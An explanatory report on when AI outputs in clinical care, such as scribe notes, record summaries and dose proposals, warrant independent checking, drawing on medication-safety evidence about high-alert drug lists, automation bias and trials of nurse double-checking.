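# Which AI Outputs in Clinical Care Need Mandatory Independent Checking

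## AI outputs in clinical care and what it means to check one

Clinical AI is software that turns information about a patient into text, a number or a proposal for a clinician to use. An AI scribe, for example, records a consultation and writes the visit note. Other tools summarise a patient's records, draft an answer to a patient's message, score a scan for signs of disease, or propose a treatment or a dose. In most of these uses, a clinician has to approve the output before it takes effect. This step is usually called review or verification, which can mean anything from a click to doing the whole task again.

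In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians reported using at least one AI application in their practice. The 81% reported in headlines also includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) lists summaries of medical research as the most common use, at 39%. Among outputs about a particular patient, discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes are the most common at 30%, with visit notes and billing codes at 28%, draft replies to patients at 19% and help with diagnosis at 17%.

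These outputs differ in how directly they affect patients. A visit note changes little on the day it enters the record, but an error in it can cause harm later, when another clinician relies on it. A message draft has a more direct effect, since the patient may read it within the hour and stop taking a tablet because of it. A risk score usually determines who gets attention and how soon, so a falsely low score does harm by delaying or preventing care. A doctor still has to turn a treatment recommendation into an order. A proposed dose needs less further work because it is already the number that will appear in the order. Pharmacists and nurses act on orders directly, and in Utah AI software now prepares one kind of order, prescription renewals.

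An AI output's distance from the patient is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes a patient in England who read in an AI-written document that they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", but the scribe had left out "null". Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one of a similar name. The stories come from Healthwatch, England's patient watchdog, whose *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports that several patients noticed errors a health professional had missed. Only 44 people, all volunteers, sent in stories, so the stories can't be used to calculate an error rate, and Healthwatch does not know whether scribes make more mistakes than doctors writing their own notes. But clinicians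 do miss some of these errors, and scribes are taking on tasks that affect care more directly. Healthwatch mentions tools that draft discharge letters and prompt staff to arrange follow-up tests.

### One false summary on its way to a patient

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes one wrong AI output. An otherwise healthy man in his mid-twenties had gone to a London hospital with severe tonsillitis. Around that time, his family doctor's practice processed a document with Annie, an Anima Health tool that suggests codes and a summary for each incoming document. The summary left out the tonsillitis and instead included chest pain, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs with doses. The sender's address was "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City", with a postcode that does not exist.

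That postcode was the earliest chance to stop the error, since an automatic address lookup would probably have rejected it before anyone read the draft. The practice's medical summariser, whose job was to review the draft, spotted the mistake and started on a corrected version, but was then distracted and saved the original by accident. After that, the false diagnosis looked like any other entry in the record. The patient was then invited to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of it. The screening service could have asked for a blood result that confirmed diabetes, but a recorded diagnosis gives no obvious reason to ask. The patient opened the letter, worried briefly and assumed it was an administrative slip. The next day he happened to have a routine blood test. The nurse questioned the diagnosis, he said he was not diabetic, and they opened his records.

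A doctor speaking for the health service called this a one-off human error. Another health service employee told Nolan that such human errors are fairly inevitable when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both can be right. The case also shows that noticing an error is not enough to stop it. The summariser spotted the mistake during review, but the wrong version was still there to save. The error finally came to light through an appointment unrelated to checking the AI.

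### Four things that go by the name of verification

A sign-off is a clinician's approval of an output, whether or not the clinician examined the content. It establishes who is responsible for the output, but it is not evidence that anyone examined it. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of an AI scribe in a cardiology clinic, states that the clinician there remains fully responsible for what they sign.

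Reading through means reading the output without going back to its source. This works well on nonsense. The cardiologists found the stomach drug pantoprazole transcribed as the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient reports no fun. Nobody who read those errors would sign off on them. Reading through does very little to catch "demyelination" without its "null", because the sentence still makes sense and could be true of another patient.

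A primed check is a second check by someone who already knows the first answer. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, gives the standard example in *Independent Double Checks*. A nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and asks a colleague to confirm that this is 5 units of insulin, which leads the colleague to look for 5 units. In an independent check, a second person or method reaches an answer before seeing the first one, and then someone compares the two. For example, a pharmacist recalculates a chemotherapy dose and prepares the syringe, and a nurse recalculates the dose from the order before looking at what the pharmacist sent. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, however, only a quarter of practitioners thought a double check had to be independent, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

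Ordinary review of an AI draft is a primed check at best, because the clinician sees the draft before forming a view. How much work an independent check would take depends on the output. Recalculating a dose may take a minute, but independently checking a visit note would mean writing the note, which would remove the reason for having the scribe. A primed check can still succeed if the checker goes to a source that the error has not affected, as the nurse in London did by asking the patient.

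### Two checkers and one wrong order

Independence also depends on the material that the two people work from. ISMP separates errors that arise inside one person's head, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors that arise in the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second person rarely repeats the same slip, but two people may both misread the same confusing label, even if they never speak to each other.

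An overdose at a San Francisco hospital, with no AI involved, shows how a clinician can accept a computer's error despite having doubts. A 16-year-old, Pablo Garcia, should have received one tablet of the antibiotic Septra, but the computer order was for 38½. The pharmacy's robot collected that number and sent them to the ward, as the blog Rough Type recounts. The nurse thought it was a lot and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016). She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the screen showed that 39 was the intended dose. She gave him the pills, and hours later he had a grand mal seizure, from which he recovered. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) lists the findings of the hospital's investigation, including an overly complex ordering program, staff worn out by constant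 alerts, and a culture that may have discouraged people from questioning the computer.

The robot and the scanner both checked the pills against the order. Neither had any other information, so their agreement was no evidence that the order itself was correct. The only evidence independent of the order was the nurse's own sense of a normal dose, but she trusted the scan instead.

As an illustration, suppose each of two checkers misses one error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error one time in 100. Now suppose a fifth of all errors are in the order that both checkers read from. Out of 100 errors, they miss all 20 of those and about one of the other 80, so nearly 21 reach the patient. A third checker reading the same order would catch less than one more. Checking against a second source, such as the patient's weight or the original letter, could catch many of the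 20.

Two AI checkers can also share a fault if they use the same model. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), AI systems reviewed each other's advice on medical consultations. Teams that mixed models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing themselves, probably because different systems make partly unrelated mistakes. Teaming did not always help, and the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review. The models also worked from the same description of the patient, so a wrong test result in it could have misled all of them.

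### How badly an error hurts

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how badly an error would harm the patient if it reached them. Two published scales grade this severity. The American scale, from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022), runs from A to I. Category A is a situation that could lead to an error. In B, an error happens but does not reach the patient. In C, it reaches the patient but causes no harm. In D, it reaches the patient and calls for monitoring to confirm that there was no harm, or for action to prevent it. E is temporary harm that needs treatment, F is temporary harm that requires or prolongs a hospital stay, and G is permanent harm. In H, the patient needs life support or similar help to survive, and I is death.

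The World Health Organization's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) grades harm as none, mild, moderate, severe or death. Mild harm is short-lived and needs little or no treatment. Moderate harm needs further treatment or a longer stay, or leaves lasting damage. Severe harm needs a life-saving or major intervention, shortens life or leaves major permanent damage. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* (Cooper, Williams and colleagues, 2018) uses the same names for its own scale and matches real incidents to them. The letters in the last column below follow from the wording of the American index, not from this paper.

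| Drug error, from Cooper and colleagues | Harm grade | NCC MERP |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription for two tablets a day where one was right; the pharmacist notices and corrects it | None | B |
| Months on azathioprine, an immune-suppressing drug, without the routine blood tests; no injury | None | C |
| Painkiller by mouth for a patient who cannot swallow; three hours in pain | Mild | E |
| Second insulin injection half an hour after the first; a night in hospital | Moderate | F |
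| Child on five times the right dose of phenobarbital, an epilepsy drug, because of a wrong pharmacy label; ventilator and intensive care | Severe | H |

Both scales grade the harm that occurred, which nobody can know when deciding in advance what to check. Betsi Cadwaladr University Health Board's *What do we mean by moderate or servere harm?* illustrates two grades with the same error, in which staff give a drug despite an allergy in the patient's notes. The harm is moderate if the patient recovers after four or more days in hospital, and severe if the reaction damages the brain. A rule about checking therefore has to go by the harm an error could plausibly do. Wu and colleagues did this by asking specialists to rate the potential harm of each action on WHO's grades. The London patient's false diabetes caused a brief worry, but the potential harm was greater because his record also contained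 invented heart disease and a list of drugs he did not take, which the next doctor could have relied on.

### Commission, omission and automation bias

An error of commission is doing or recommending something wrong, and an error of omission is leaving out something that should be there. In WHO's example, bowel cancer screening begins with a test for hidden blood. Going straight to a colonoscopy is an error of commission, and never arranging the test is an error of omission. AI scribes make both kinds of error. The Next Web reports that one note said a doctor had told a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed, and that another left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine.

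*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested an AI scribe that could also see medicine packaging in a simulation of patients going through their medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, with 36 errors classed as commissions and 10 as omissions. One of the commissions was a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergies, which also omitted the allergy, so the two kinds of error are less distinct than their definitions suggest.

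Someone who reads only the AI output may notice a wrong drug name, but nothing in the output shows that an instruction is missing. This is a concern for AI treatment advice, where Wu and colleagues found that most of the severe errors were omissions.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence oneself, makes both kinds of error harder to catch. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into the same two kinds: clinicians follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or they fail to act because the software did not prompt them.

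The review *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of deference to AI. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real products do not make errors in this pattern, so the percentages do not carry over to a clinic. Still, these were specialists with the image in front of them, and when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time. People also defer more when an output is harder to corroborate, according to *Cognitive reshaping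 and resurgence of humanness*, so review tends to be weakest where the clinician most needs it.

### What a check has to earn

Every check takes someone's time. If a check takes *t* minutes, a share *e* of outputs contain an error that matters, and the check catches a share *c* of those errors, then catching one error takes *t*/(*e* × *c*) minutes on average. For example, if each check takes two minutes, one output in 50 contains an error, and the check catches half of them, catching one error takes 200 minutes. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend catching a fivefold overdose in a child, but an absurd amount for a misspelt street name. If reviewers become less attentive and the same two-minute check catches only one error in 20, catching one takes 2,000 minutes, or more than 33 hours.

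The catch rate therefore matters as much as the harm, and it cannot be assumed. In the studies that ISMP collects, a second person caught anywhere from 15% to 100% of errors, depending on the error and on how the check was set up. The rate also changes when a hospital adds more checks. Lack of time is a recurring reason why double checks fail, and ISMP, which supports them, recommends them only for a few carefully chosen tasks and drugs. Hospitals therefore need to find out, for each kind of AI output, whether its errors could do enough harm to justify the time spent checking and whether the check in use catches those errors.

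## High-alert drug lists and the dosing errors behind them

ISMP published its first list of high-alert medications in 1989, with six drugs on it. ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) defines these as drugs with a heightened risk of significant harm when used in error. Mistakes with them "may or may not be more common" than with other drugs. A drug qualifies because of how much harm an error could do, regardless of how often errors happen, so one that nurses handle correctly almost every time still belongs on the list if the rare mistake kills people.

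### How a drug gets on the list

To compile its list, ISMP starts with errors that practitioners report to its national programme, harmful errors in the medical literature, and studies of the drugs involved. It then surveys practitioners about which drugs they consider high-alert, and its clinical staff and advisers review the result. By 2018 the list had grown to 21 classes of drug, including opioids, insulin, blood thinners and chemotherapy, plus 12 individually named drugs. The original six are all still on the latest version, according to ISMP (2024).

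This method gives little information about how often errors happen, because reporting is voluntary and nobody counts the doses that went right. In its best practices for hospitals, ISMP (2024) counted 52 reports between 1999 and 2019 for oxytocin, which doctors use to start or strengthen labour. A quarter of them involved harm to a mother or baby. These reports must be only a fraction of the oxytocin errors in American births over that period. The surveys measure opinion, and fewer people now answer them. ISMP (2007) had 770 respondents, while the 2023 survey had 100, according to NABP, the association of American pharmacy boards. A few credible reports would be useless for ranking drugs by error rate, but they can establish that a particular mistake kills, so these weaknesses matter less for a list based on consequences.

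The main addition to the list in 2024 was tranexamic acid injection, which reduces bleeding, for instance after childbirth, and should be given into a vein. If it is injected into the spine by mistake, it poisons the nerves and kills about half of patients, and survivors often have seizures or paraplegia. Staff can easily make this mistake because operating rooms and delivery wards often store the vials near local anaesthetics that are meant for the spine. In the United States, some of these anaesthetics came with the same blue cap, and someone looking down into a drawer of upright vials sees only the caps. These areas are also less likely to have barcode scanning. ISMP first published a warning in November 2015, more than eight years before the drug was added to the list.

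### Double checks among the other safeguards

The safeguards ISMP suggests for drugs on the list include standard ways of ordering, storing and preparing them, better information, restricted access, warning labels, automated alerts, and redundancies such as double checks. A drug's being on the list does not automatically mean that a second person checks it.

In January 2026, ISMP ranked safeguards by how well they work. The top group includes barcode scanning and designs that block an error, such as a syringe that does not fit the wrong tube or a hard stop in the ordering software. Independent double checks are in the middle group, with checklists and alerts, because they depend partly on human vigilance. The bottom group includes training, reminders to be careful, and rules, which ISMP considers unreliable because people frequently break them. One kind of double check is also in the bottom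 group. ISMP's example is a rule that pharmacies that seldom prepare children's medicines must have two people check every such preparation.

The cancer drug vincristine shows why a design change can protect patients better than a second person's check. Vincristine must be given into a vein, and it destroys the nervous system if it enters the spinal fluid. ISMP counts more than 130 cases of accidental spinal injection worldwide, often because someone picked up the vincristine syringe instead of another syringe meant for the same patient's spine. Two nurses could both misidentify a syringe. The remedy was to dilute the drug in a small bag, which holds too much fluid to inject into the spine. ISMP knows of no case in which vincristine from such a bag was accidentally given into the spine.

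ISMP's 2024–2025 best practices tell hospitals to limit double checks to selected drugs with the greatest risk of error, such as chemotherapy, opioid infusions, intravenous insulin and heparin infusions. A drug goes on the high-alert list because of the harm it could cause, and the hospital then has to ask what could go wrong and whether a second person would notice. ISMP considers a barcode scan more reliable than a double check for confirming the drug, dose and patient. A second person at the bedside may be the best way to catch a wrongly programmed infusion pump.

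A chemotherapy example from the same article shows how hospitals can check one thing repeatedly and miss another. Many chemotherapy doses depend on the patient's body surface area. The prescriber calculates it, the software recalculates it, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists check it, and the hospital is deciding whether a nurse must calculate it too. But nobody verifies that the order is for the correct day of the correct treatment cycle. Using one of the existing checks to verify this would do more good than adding another recalculation, but ISMP warns that staff tend to regard the existing number of checks as exactly right and may resist losing any.

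According to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 hospital best practices for medication safety*, the current edition, for 2026–2027, keeps 12 practices and adds three, which cover injections that staff push into a vein by hand, barcode scanning and safety culture. The 15 practices still cover high-alert drugs. None of the three new practices includes a check by a second person.

Strong safeguards can also weaken. ISMP's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals* (2026) reports on a survey of 93 respondents, most of them in American hospitals, about the new practices. Only 53% reported full compliance with steps to stop staff from scanning a "proxy" barcode instead of the one on the product in hand. The barriers included that nurses can find barcode images online and that some users take the scanner's beep as approval of the drug, when it means only that the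 scanner has read the code.

### How doses go wrong

Methotrexate is a cancer drug that doctors also prescribe for rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis, usually as tablets taken once a week. Because most tablets are taken daily, doctors sometimes order methotrexate daily out of habit, and pharmacists approve the order for the same reason. Patients also sometimes misread the instructions. A patient who takes the weekly dose every day gets seven times the intended amount. ISMP has received reports of harmful and fatal errors since 1996, many of which occurred after the patient had gone home. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration removed a dosing option from the label that split the weekly dose into three parts taken 12 hours apart. Some patients had died after continuing that schedule for days.

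ISMP recommends that ordering software default to weekly dosing for methotrexate, and that a hard stop block any daily order until someone verifies a suitable cancer diagnosis. The hard stop is more precise than a warning on every methotrexate order because it responds to a combination of drug, frequency and diagnosis that is nearly always wrong, so it interrupts very few correct orders. It can't prevent mistakes patients make at home, so ISMP also wants staff to check the printed instructions and have the patient repeat them back.

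Tenfold errors usually come from a misplaced decimal point or an extra zero. Children are especially at risk because their doses depend on weight. A newborn may weigh 3.5 kg and an eleven-year-old 35 kg, so a tenfold overdose for the newborn can be an ordinary dose for the older child and not look strange on its own. Errors can also start with the recorded weight. If a nurse weighs a 20 kg child in pounds and enters 44 in the kilogram field, every weight-based dose will be 2.2 times too high. A colleague who independently recalculates the dose from the recorded weight will get the same wrong answer, so ISMP recommends locking scales to metric units.

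Few figures exist on how often tenfold errors occur. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users in the Design of Medication-Related Alerts* cites one American hospital where dosing alerts for psychiatric drugs cut the incidence of these errors from 5% to 3%. Balasuriya, Vyles and Bakerman (2017), in *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts reduces prescribing errors*, found fewer prescribing errors in a pediatric intensive care unit after it introduced dose limits. But many errors occur after prescribing. In *Prevention of pediatric medication errors by hospital pharmacists*, pharmacists at a children's hospital reviewed every order, yet half of the potentially harmful errors happened when staff gave the drug, so reviewing prescriptions could not have caught them.

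Insulin and heparin, a blood thinner, are measured in units, and the number of units in a millilitre depends on the product. U-500 insulin is five times as concentrated as ordinary insulin, so the same volume contains five times the dose. With infusions, staff can hang the right bag for the right patient and still set the wrong rate. Confusing similar drugs can cause errors just as large. In Drug Topics' *High-Alert Medications*, safety specialist Cohen calls sevenfold overdoses "not uncommon" when staff confuse morphine with the stronger opioid hydromorphone. These accounts show how the errors happen and how large they can be, but they don't include a rate that a hospital could use to calculate the benefit of a check.

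### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

*Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age* (Salber, 2015) describes how a 2013 overdose at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), began with a pharmacist's attempt to correct an order. A junior doctor had ordered Septra for Pablo Garcia in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The pharmacist asked the doctor to change the dose to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. The doctor typed 160, meaning the total, but the hospital had set up its software to keep the unit from the previous entry, so the order became 160 mg per kilogram. At one tablet per kilogram, the resulting dose of 38½ tablets implies that the boy weighed about 38½ kg.

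The software required a pharmacist to cross-check the wrong order, but according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse all let it through despite alerts. The nurse was filling in on an unfamiliar ward, and the barcode scan had settled her doubts. Pablo was in hospital for a colonoscopy, and his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills beforehand, so the large number seemed less odd. In WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the UCSF doctor Robert Wachter recalls the nurse telling him she had thought Pablo was a good kid for taking them all. Staff discovered the error only when Pablo complained of tingling and numbness, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016).

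Septra is a common antibiotic for urinary and skin infections, and ISMP's list had no antibiotics on it even in 2018. A rule requiring a double check for listed drugs would therefore have let the order through. Adding Septra to the list afterwards would help only with future Septra overdoses. The warning sign was the quantity, since hardly any drug is taken 38 tablets at a time.

*Looking for Meds in All the Wrong Places*, published on the US government patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes a fatal error that was also evident from the quantity of the drug. A doctor correctly ordered 800 mg of the epilepsy drug phenytoin, but a nurse read it as 8,000 mg. The correct dose needed four vials. The nurse took 32 from three dispensing machines and used two infusion bags to give a dose that killed the patient within minutes. The 2018 list did not name phenytoin either. A limit on the number of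 vials for one dose might have stopped the nurse at the first machine, if the machines shared their counts.

However, a rule about quantity would miss errors such as giving one vial of tranexamic acid instead of one vial of anaesthetic, because one vial is a normal quantity.

| Error | Size of the dose | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in pounds entered as kilograms | 2.2 times | A fresh weighing in kilograms |
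| Usual volume drawn from U-500 insulin | 5 times | The concentration on the vial |
| Hydromorphone mistaken for morphine | About 7 times | The drug name on the product |
| Weekly methotrexate taken daily | 7 times | A daily schedule without a cancer diagnosis |
| 800 mg of phenytoin read as 8,000 mg | 10 times | 32 vials |
| Septra in mg per kg instead of mg | 38½ times | 38½ tablets |

### How much a list of names covers

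The listed drugs do account for much of the worst harm. *Joint Commission IDs five high-alert meds* describes an early analysis by the main American hospital accreditor, in which a short list of drugs caused most of the medication errors that led to death or serious injury. The five were insulin, opiates, concentrated potassium, intravenous blood thinners such as heparin, and concentrated salt solution. ISMP likewise reports that high-alert drugs rank first among drugs involved in errors with moderate to severe outcomes. But "most" is imprecise, and the findings cover only incidents that someone noticed and reported. They are also partly circular, because ISMP uses reports of harmful errors to choose which drugs to list. Even if the listed drugs cause most of the serious harm, drugs like phenytoin could still cause many deaths.

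Hospitals do not all use the same list. Drug Topics quotes a medication safety officer who advises each organisation to start from ISMP's list and adapt it to its own assessments. Adapting the list can be sensible, since a hospital without a cancer ward has little use for rules about vincristine, but the same drug may then be high-alert in one hospital and not in another. The February 2026 list from Health PEI (2026), the health service of Prince Edward Island in Canada, includes long-acting antipsychotic injections and drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy, which ISMP's 2018 American list did not. It omits sulfonylureas, a group of diabetes tablets on the American list, and does not name tranexamic acid. ISMP says some American hospitals have neither a well-reasoned list nor solid procedures for the drugs on it.

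Lists also tend to grow. A bad incident is a reason to add a drug, but years without one may not lead to its removal, because they can look like proof that the listing works. Health PEI treats any new drug in a listed class as high-alert until the next update. If every listed drug required a double check, the time spent checking would rise quickly. Suppose a ward gives 40 doses a day of its most dangerous infusions, and each check takes a colleague three minutes. Those checks would take two hours a day. Adding 200 doses of listed tablets would raise the total to 12 hours, and most of the extra time would go to doses for which a barcode scan is a better check.

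Clinicians override more than 90% of computerized medication alerts in some settings, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, and dismissing them can become a habit that extends to true alerts. Nobody has established how many irrelevant alerts a prescriber can tolerate. The 90% figure does not directly apply to double checks, because in a double check a colleague is waiting for an answer. But ISMP finds the same habit in failed double checks, where the second person does the check with little real appraisal.

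### From drug names to AI outputs

As with high-alert drugs, what an AI output would do to the patient should decide whether it needs a check. A draft message that changes an insulin dose would need one, but a draft that confirms an appointment time would not. The model's stated confidence should not remove the requirement, because confidence is at best an estimate of how likely an error is, and ISMP deliberately leaves likelihood out of its definition of a high-alert drug. In San Francisco, the barcode scan confirmed the order for 38½ tablets just as it would have confirmed a correct one. A rule based on consequences also still applies after a software update, because a tenfold insulin overdose is just as dangerous even though the new model may make fewer or different mistakes.

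Likelihood still matters when a hospital chooses the type of check, as it does for drugs. The methotrexate hard stop suggests that hospitals can limit interruptions by looking for a dangerous combination instead of a single word. Sending every AI-written note that contains the word "insulin" to a second reader would flag thousands of harmless sentences. A rule limited to notes that change an insulin dose, or state one that differs from the current prescription, would flag far fewer.

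Other parts of the method do not transfer as well. A prescription has separate fields for drug, dose and frequency, which software can compare with limits, but a visit note is free text. A drug list would not catch the London patient's false diabetes diagnosis or a missing "null". Omissions are even harder to catch. If a scribe leaves out the patient's blood thinner, a rule that searches the note for blood thinners finds nothing to flag. The rule would have to start from the patient's existing medication list and check for drugs missing from the note.

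## Two nurses checking one drug

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the rule that two nurses must check certain drugs to American hospitals in the 1960s. The hospitals borrowed the engineering principle of redundancy, in which a second part does the job if the first one fails, without testing whether it worked with people. The practice is now close to universal. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) reviewed the medicines policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All 82 required a double check for controlled drugs such as morphine, 78% required one for drugs given to children, and 77% for drugs given into a vein.

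With controlled drugs, the second nurse also acts as a witness, which makes theft harder even if that nurse doesn't look closely at the dose. A double check protects against error only if it catches mistakes that one nurse would have missed.

### Five thousand doses in Sydney

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020) measured double-checking in everyday use at a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers, who did not see the prescriptions, recorded what each nurse gave and what any second nurse did. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records and counted the errors.

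The hospital's policy called for independent checks on most drugs and included a flow chart showing that the first nurse should not tell the second what to expect. Nurses did an independent check on 36 (1.0%) of the 3,563 doses that required a double check. They did a primed check, in which they shared at least one detail, on 92.5% of the doses, and an incomplete check or none on the other 6.5%.

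The primed checks made no measurable difference. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without. The rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing. The errors were no less serious with a double check. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 doses went without a full double check, so a moderate benefit remains possible. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to analyse, so those could still work too.

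The second check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one 416 times. Doses with these checks had fewer errors, 29 per 100 compared with 37 for doses without one, and the errors were less serious. Yet only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so priming can't be the whole reason the mandatory checks achieved so little. Perhaps a nurse who chooses to ask has a particular doubt, and the colleague checks that point. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, which fits this explanation. But nurses also asked more often when they were not juggling another task, and an unhurried nurse may make fewer mistakes anyway. The researchers adjusted for multitasking, though such adjustments rarely capture everything.

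Each double check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. At 1,800 doses a day, the hospital spent about 133 nurse-hours a day on second checks, the equivalent of 16 or 17 full eight-hour shifts. The researchers estimated the cost at about A$2.7 million a year.

### Why so few checks are independent

Nurses may never have learned that independence matters. Of the English policies that Halligan and colleagues read, 63% required the check to be independent, but only 26% explained how or why to do one. The researchers also surveyed 48 medication safety officers in NHS trusts. Only 4% thought staff always followed the policy, and the most common answer was "some of the time". One officer said the first nurse usually asks "can you check this morphine?", when they should ask the second nurse what the drug is.

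Ward conditions also make double-checking harder. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip the check or do it less thoroughly because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a free colleague, or because they consider the dose low-risk. Reminders, teaching and barcode-based audits raised compliance in some studies. However, researchers often count a check as done if the record shows two signatures, a measure on which the Sydney nurses would have scored very well.

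People skip most steps of a double check even when they know they are in an exercise. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors prepared an opioid, the typical participant performed one of the seven steps. About half confirmed the dose, and fewer than 30% did any of the others.

### Planted errors

Ward studies can't give a true catch rate, because nobody knows about the errors that everyone missed. They are also few and mostly weak. In their systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 measured whether double checking reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether or how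 they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

An older comparison, which *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites as a classic, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. That is one error avoided for about every 1,160 double checks, and the researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically. Error rates of three per 1,000 and 72 per 100 can't be counts of the same thing, so the two studies are hard to compare.

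In a simulation, researchers know how many errors there are because they plant them. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) assigned 43 pairs of intensive care and emergency nurses to single or double checks while they treated a simulated adult with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The planted errors were a wrong vial and a wrong weight-based dose. Every pair using double checks noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of pairs using single checks. Seven of the 21 double-check pairs (33%) noticed the wrong dose, compared with two of the 22 single-check pairs (9%). A nurse can catch a wrong vial by comparing the label with the order, but has to redo the calculation to catch a wrong dose. In some pairs, the second nurse talked the first out of a justified worry or hurried them along.

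The checker's task can matter more than the number of checkers. ISMP cites a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for doses meant for another patient. The nurses caught 15% of these errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers. ISMP also illustrates the value of an independent check with a 95% catch rate, which would reduce wrong doses from one in ten to one in 200. But that rate comes from studies of pharmacy staff checking at a counter or bench, and nurses at the bedside work in very different conditions.

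### Two nurses who each catch two-thirds

In March 2026, Westbrook's group published a randomised simulation trial of independent double checking, which Westbrook describes as the first test of whether independence helps. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations, two nurses in each. Each pair used single checks for some sets of drugs and independent double checks for others, in random order. Over 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to detect a planted error. They caught 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks.

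A simple calculation shows what a second nurse could have added. One nurse misses 33.7% of errors. If the second nurse is equally good and the two nurses' misses are unrelated, both miss the same error 0.337 × 0.337 = 11.4% of the time, so together they catch 88.6%. In other words, out of 100 errors the first nurse catches 66 and leaves 34, and the second should find 22 of those. In the trial the second nurse added only 11. The same calculation for nurses with more and less experience gives very different results:

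| Nurses | Single check, measured | Two nurses with unrelated misses, calculated | Independent double check, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |

The calculated column assumes that both nurses in a pair perform at their group's average. Experienced nurses came within four percentage points of the calculated rate, close enough for chance to explain the gap. Early-career nurses fell almost 26 points short and did no better with a second checker than alone.

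Even two nurses who both try their hardest would probably fall short of 88.6%, because some errors are harder for everyone to see, just as a confusing label can mislead both readers. Suppose a nurse catches 95% of the planted errors in an easy half and 37.6% in a hard half, which still averages 66.3%. Two nurses who never influence each other would then catch nearly all the easy errors but only 61% of the hard ones, or about 80% overall. This difference in difficulty alone would account for three-quarters of the gap between 88.6% and 77.7%.

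Hard-to-catch errors can't explain the early-career result, because a second person making the same effort should still find some errors the first missed. The researchers found evidence of social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task they share. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. If they caught 73% alone, they caught roughly 58% as first checker. The second checker raised the pair's total to 67%, which was still lower than the rate for one nurse checking alone.

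Westbrook's summary is that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. This has to mean each nurse individually, since a pair together caught more errors than a nurse working alone. A hospital deciding on a policy should care about the pair's detection rate, because the errors that both nurses miss reach the patient.

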